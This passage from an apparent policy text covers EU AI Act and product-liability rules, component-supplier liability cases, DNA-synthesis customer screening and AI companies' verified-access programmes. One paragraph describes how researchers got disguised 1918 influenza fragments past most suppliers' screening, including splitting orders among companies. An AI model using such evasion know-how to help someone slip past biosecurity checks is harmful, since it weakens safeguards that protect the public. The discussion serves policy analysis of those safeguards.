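A new ban in the Act sets different standards for providers and users. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and it starts on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, explains that a provider breaks the ban by marketing a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material,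 so generating an image by accident isn't a violation.

This reflects what the provider and the user can each know. The provider can test what the system produces but can't see what every user intends, while the user knows their own intention but may be unable to judge the safeguards. An image also doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Under the regulation, if a system is meant to produce intimate images of real people, its provider's safeguards should therefore include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor had corrected their essay because a model cannot determine whether someone consented, and a record of consent would provide that information.

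### Product liability

When an ordinary product injures someone in the EU, product liability law determines who pays, not the AI Act, which regulates AI systems. Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and two other regulations but did not change this date.

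The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or over the internet. (Free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt.) A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider, among other things:

- how people could reasonably be expected to use the product
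- the foreseeable effect on it of other products that people are likely to use with it
- its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale
- the needs of the group of users it is meant for

All of these are facts about the context, but they cover only the foreseeable part of it. For the invented sedative that harmed adults taking a second drug, a court would ask whether the manufacturer should have expected the combination. In most member states, a manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Thalidomide's makers might have tried that defence.

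The directive also covers products whose context changes after they are sold. A manufacturer that still controls its software, for example by sending updates, can be liable for a defect that arises later, including one caused by the lack of a necessary security update. Such a manufacturer can therefore no longer count on avoiding liability if it leaves its software unchanged while attackers get better at breaking it.

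An oracle is software and so a product, but its answers fit the directive's definition of a product less easily. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or bare source code, but the directive includes files that contain what a machine needs to make an object automatically. A molecule's structure printed on a page would probably count as information, while a file that runs an automated laboratory might count as a product, even if both led to the same tablets.

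American law has long limited the liability of companies that make parts for other people's products. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published a version of this rule in 1998. Under it, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the final product and that combination caused the harm. A company that sells a sound part and leaves the rest to the buyer is normally not liable.

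The chemical company DuPont benefited from this rule. It had sold the plastic Teflon to Vitek, a small Texas company that used it in jaw implants. The implants broke down and injured many patients. Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont, but a federal appeals court ruled in DuPont's favour in 1996. Teflon was safe in many other products, and Vitek had designed the implant. The ruling made sense for DuPont, but the patients had nobody left with enough money to compensate them.

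The rule also gives suppliers a reason to avoid learning about the final product. A supplier that asks detailed questions about it and helps adapt its part is more likely to prevent an accident, but also more likely to count as having taken a "substantial part" in the design. An AI company faces this conflict when customers want help fitting a model into a medical device.

The US Supreme Court limited a similar defence in 2019, in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries*. Manufacturers had supplied the US Navy with pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly. The equipment often came without the asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it knows or should know that the combination will be dangerous, and it has no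 reason to think users will realise this. The decision applies only to maritime cases. It does not require manufacturers to warn about everything a buyer might add, which the Court thought would burden them too much.

### Customer checks before delivery

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. A supplier of something very dangerous can instead check its customers before selling to them, as many companies that make DNA to order already do.

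US government guidance, first published in 2010 and revised in 2023, recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen both the order and the buyer. Under the guidance, they confirm the customer's identity and look for signs that the order isn't legitimate. If the DNA matches a sequence of concern, they also ask what the customer will use it for and check that the answer fits the customer's institution and work. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a similar protocol.

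Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested such checks by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the fragments. The test shows that customer checks do little if the order doesn't look suspicious, because companies ask their closest questions only after software has flagged the DNA. An attacker can also divide an order among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. Building the virus still takes considerable skill, and the test doesn't show that an amateur could have done it.

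The OPCW's working group found that some companies offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis with little or no check on who is using them. It suggested that suppliers confirm users' identity and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose before giving them advanced capabilities. It also recommended a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of requests, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and rapid work on new ingredients with no clear commercial reason. These signs can be hard to interpret, because a drug company hiding a promising molecule from its competitors might show all three.

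### Verified access to AI models

AI companies have begun to give vetted users more help. In August 2025, OpenAI described a special access programme for life scientists alongside GPT-5. Before admitting an organisation, the company considers its work, safety controls and planned use. Admitted researchers can get detailed answers to biological questions that the ordinary model would decline, but the model is still meant to refuse help with weapons. Anthropic set up exemptions from some of its biology filters for vetted customers when it tightened its safeguards in May 2025.

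In February 2026, OpenAI added a computer security programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and researchers who need the most permissive models can ask for an invitation. Participants still may not steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI explains that a request to find weaknesses in code could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix them, or from an attacker. The answer would be the same for both, so the company looks for evidence about the person asking.

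Who a person is gives only weak evidence of what they intend to do. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's case. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check of employer, training and stated purpose.

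Checks also turn away people with good reasons. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them want to do harm. If the check stops 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, the results are:

- dangerous applicants stopped: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- legitimate applicants rejected: 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000

That may be justified if each of the nine could have caused an epidemic, but not if they could only have defaced a few websites. The burden is also uneven, because a student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a little-known university has fewer documents to show than an employee of a large company, and may need the help more.

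A company can learn little about whether its access programme works from the number of people admitted. To judge that, it would need to know how many admitted users went on to do harm, which it may never discover, and how much useful work the rejected applicants would have done. It can measure smaller things, such as how often trained testers with false identities get in, or how often rejected applicants win an appeal.

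### After a design is copied

Customer checks work best for things that run out, because a supplier who becomes suspicious of a customer can refuse the next delivery of chlorine or DNA. The quantity ordered is also useful evidence of purpose, as it was with Iraq's furnaces. A supplier of designs can't rely on either, because the customer needs only one copy of a molecular structure, whether to make a single test tube of the substance or a thousand tonnes.

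A verified chemist can forward an oracle's answer to someone who would have failed the check, or a thief can take it from the chemist's computer. American export rules mostly don't apply to information that is already public, so they offer little protection once someone has posted the design online. The OPCW's working group lists chemistry tools that anyone can install and run on their own computer, where no supplier sees the requests.

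The company that runs an oracle could keep some control by sending the design directly to a laboratory that makes the molecule and ships the customer only a small amount. The customer would then have to come back for more, and the laboratory could ask why. A skilled chemist might still work out the structure from the sample.

Laws based on purpose don't depend on controlling copies of a design. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime for people under their jurisdiction to develop, acquire or use chemical weapons. A chemist who found a structure in a forwarded email and made the molecule to poison people would commit that crime, regardless of who first asked for the design. The police would still have to find the chemist, probably through ordinary-looking purchases of ingredients or equipment.
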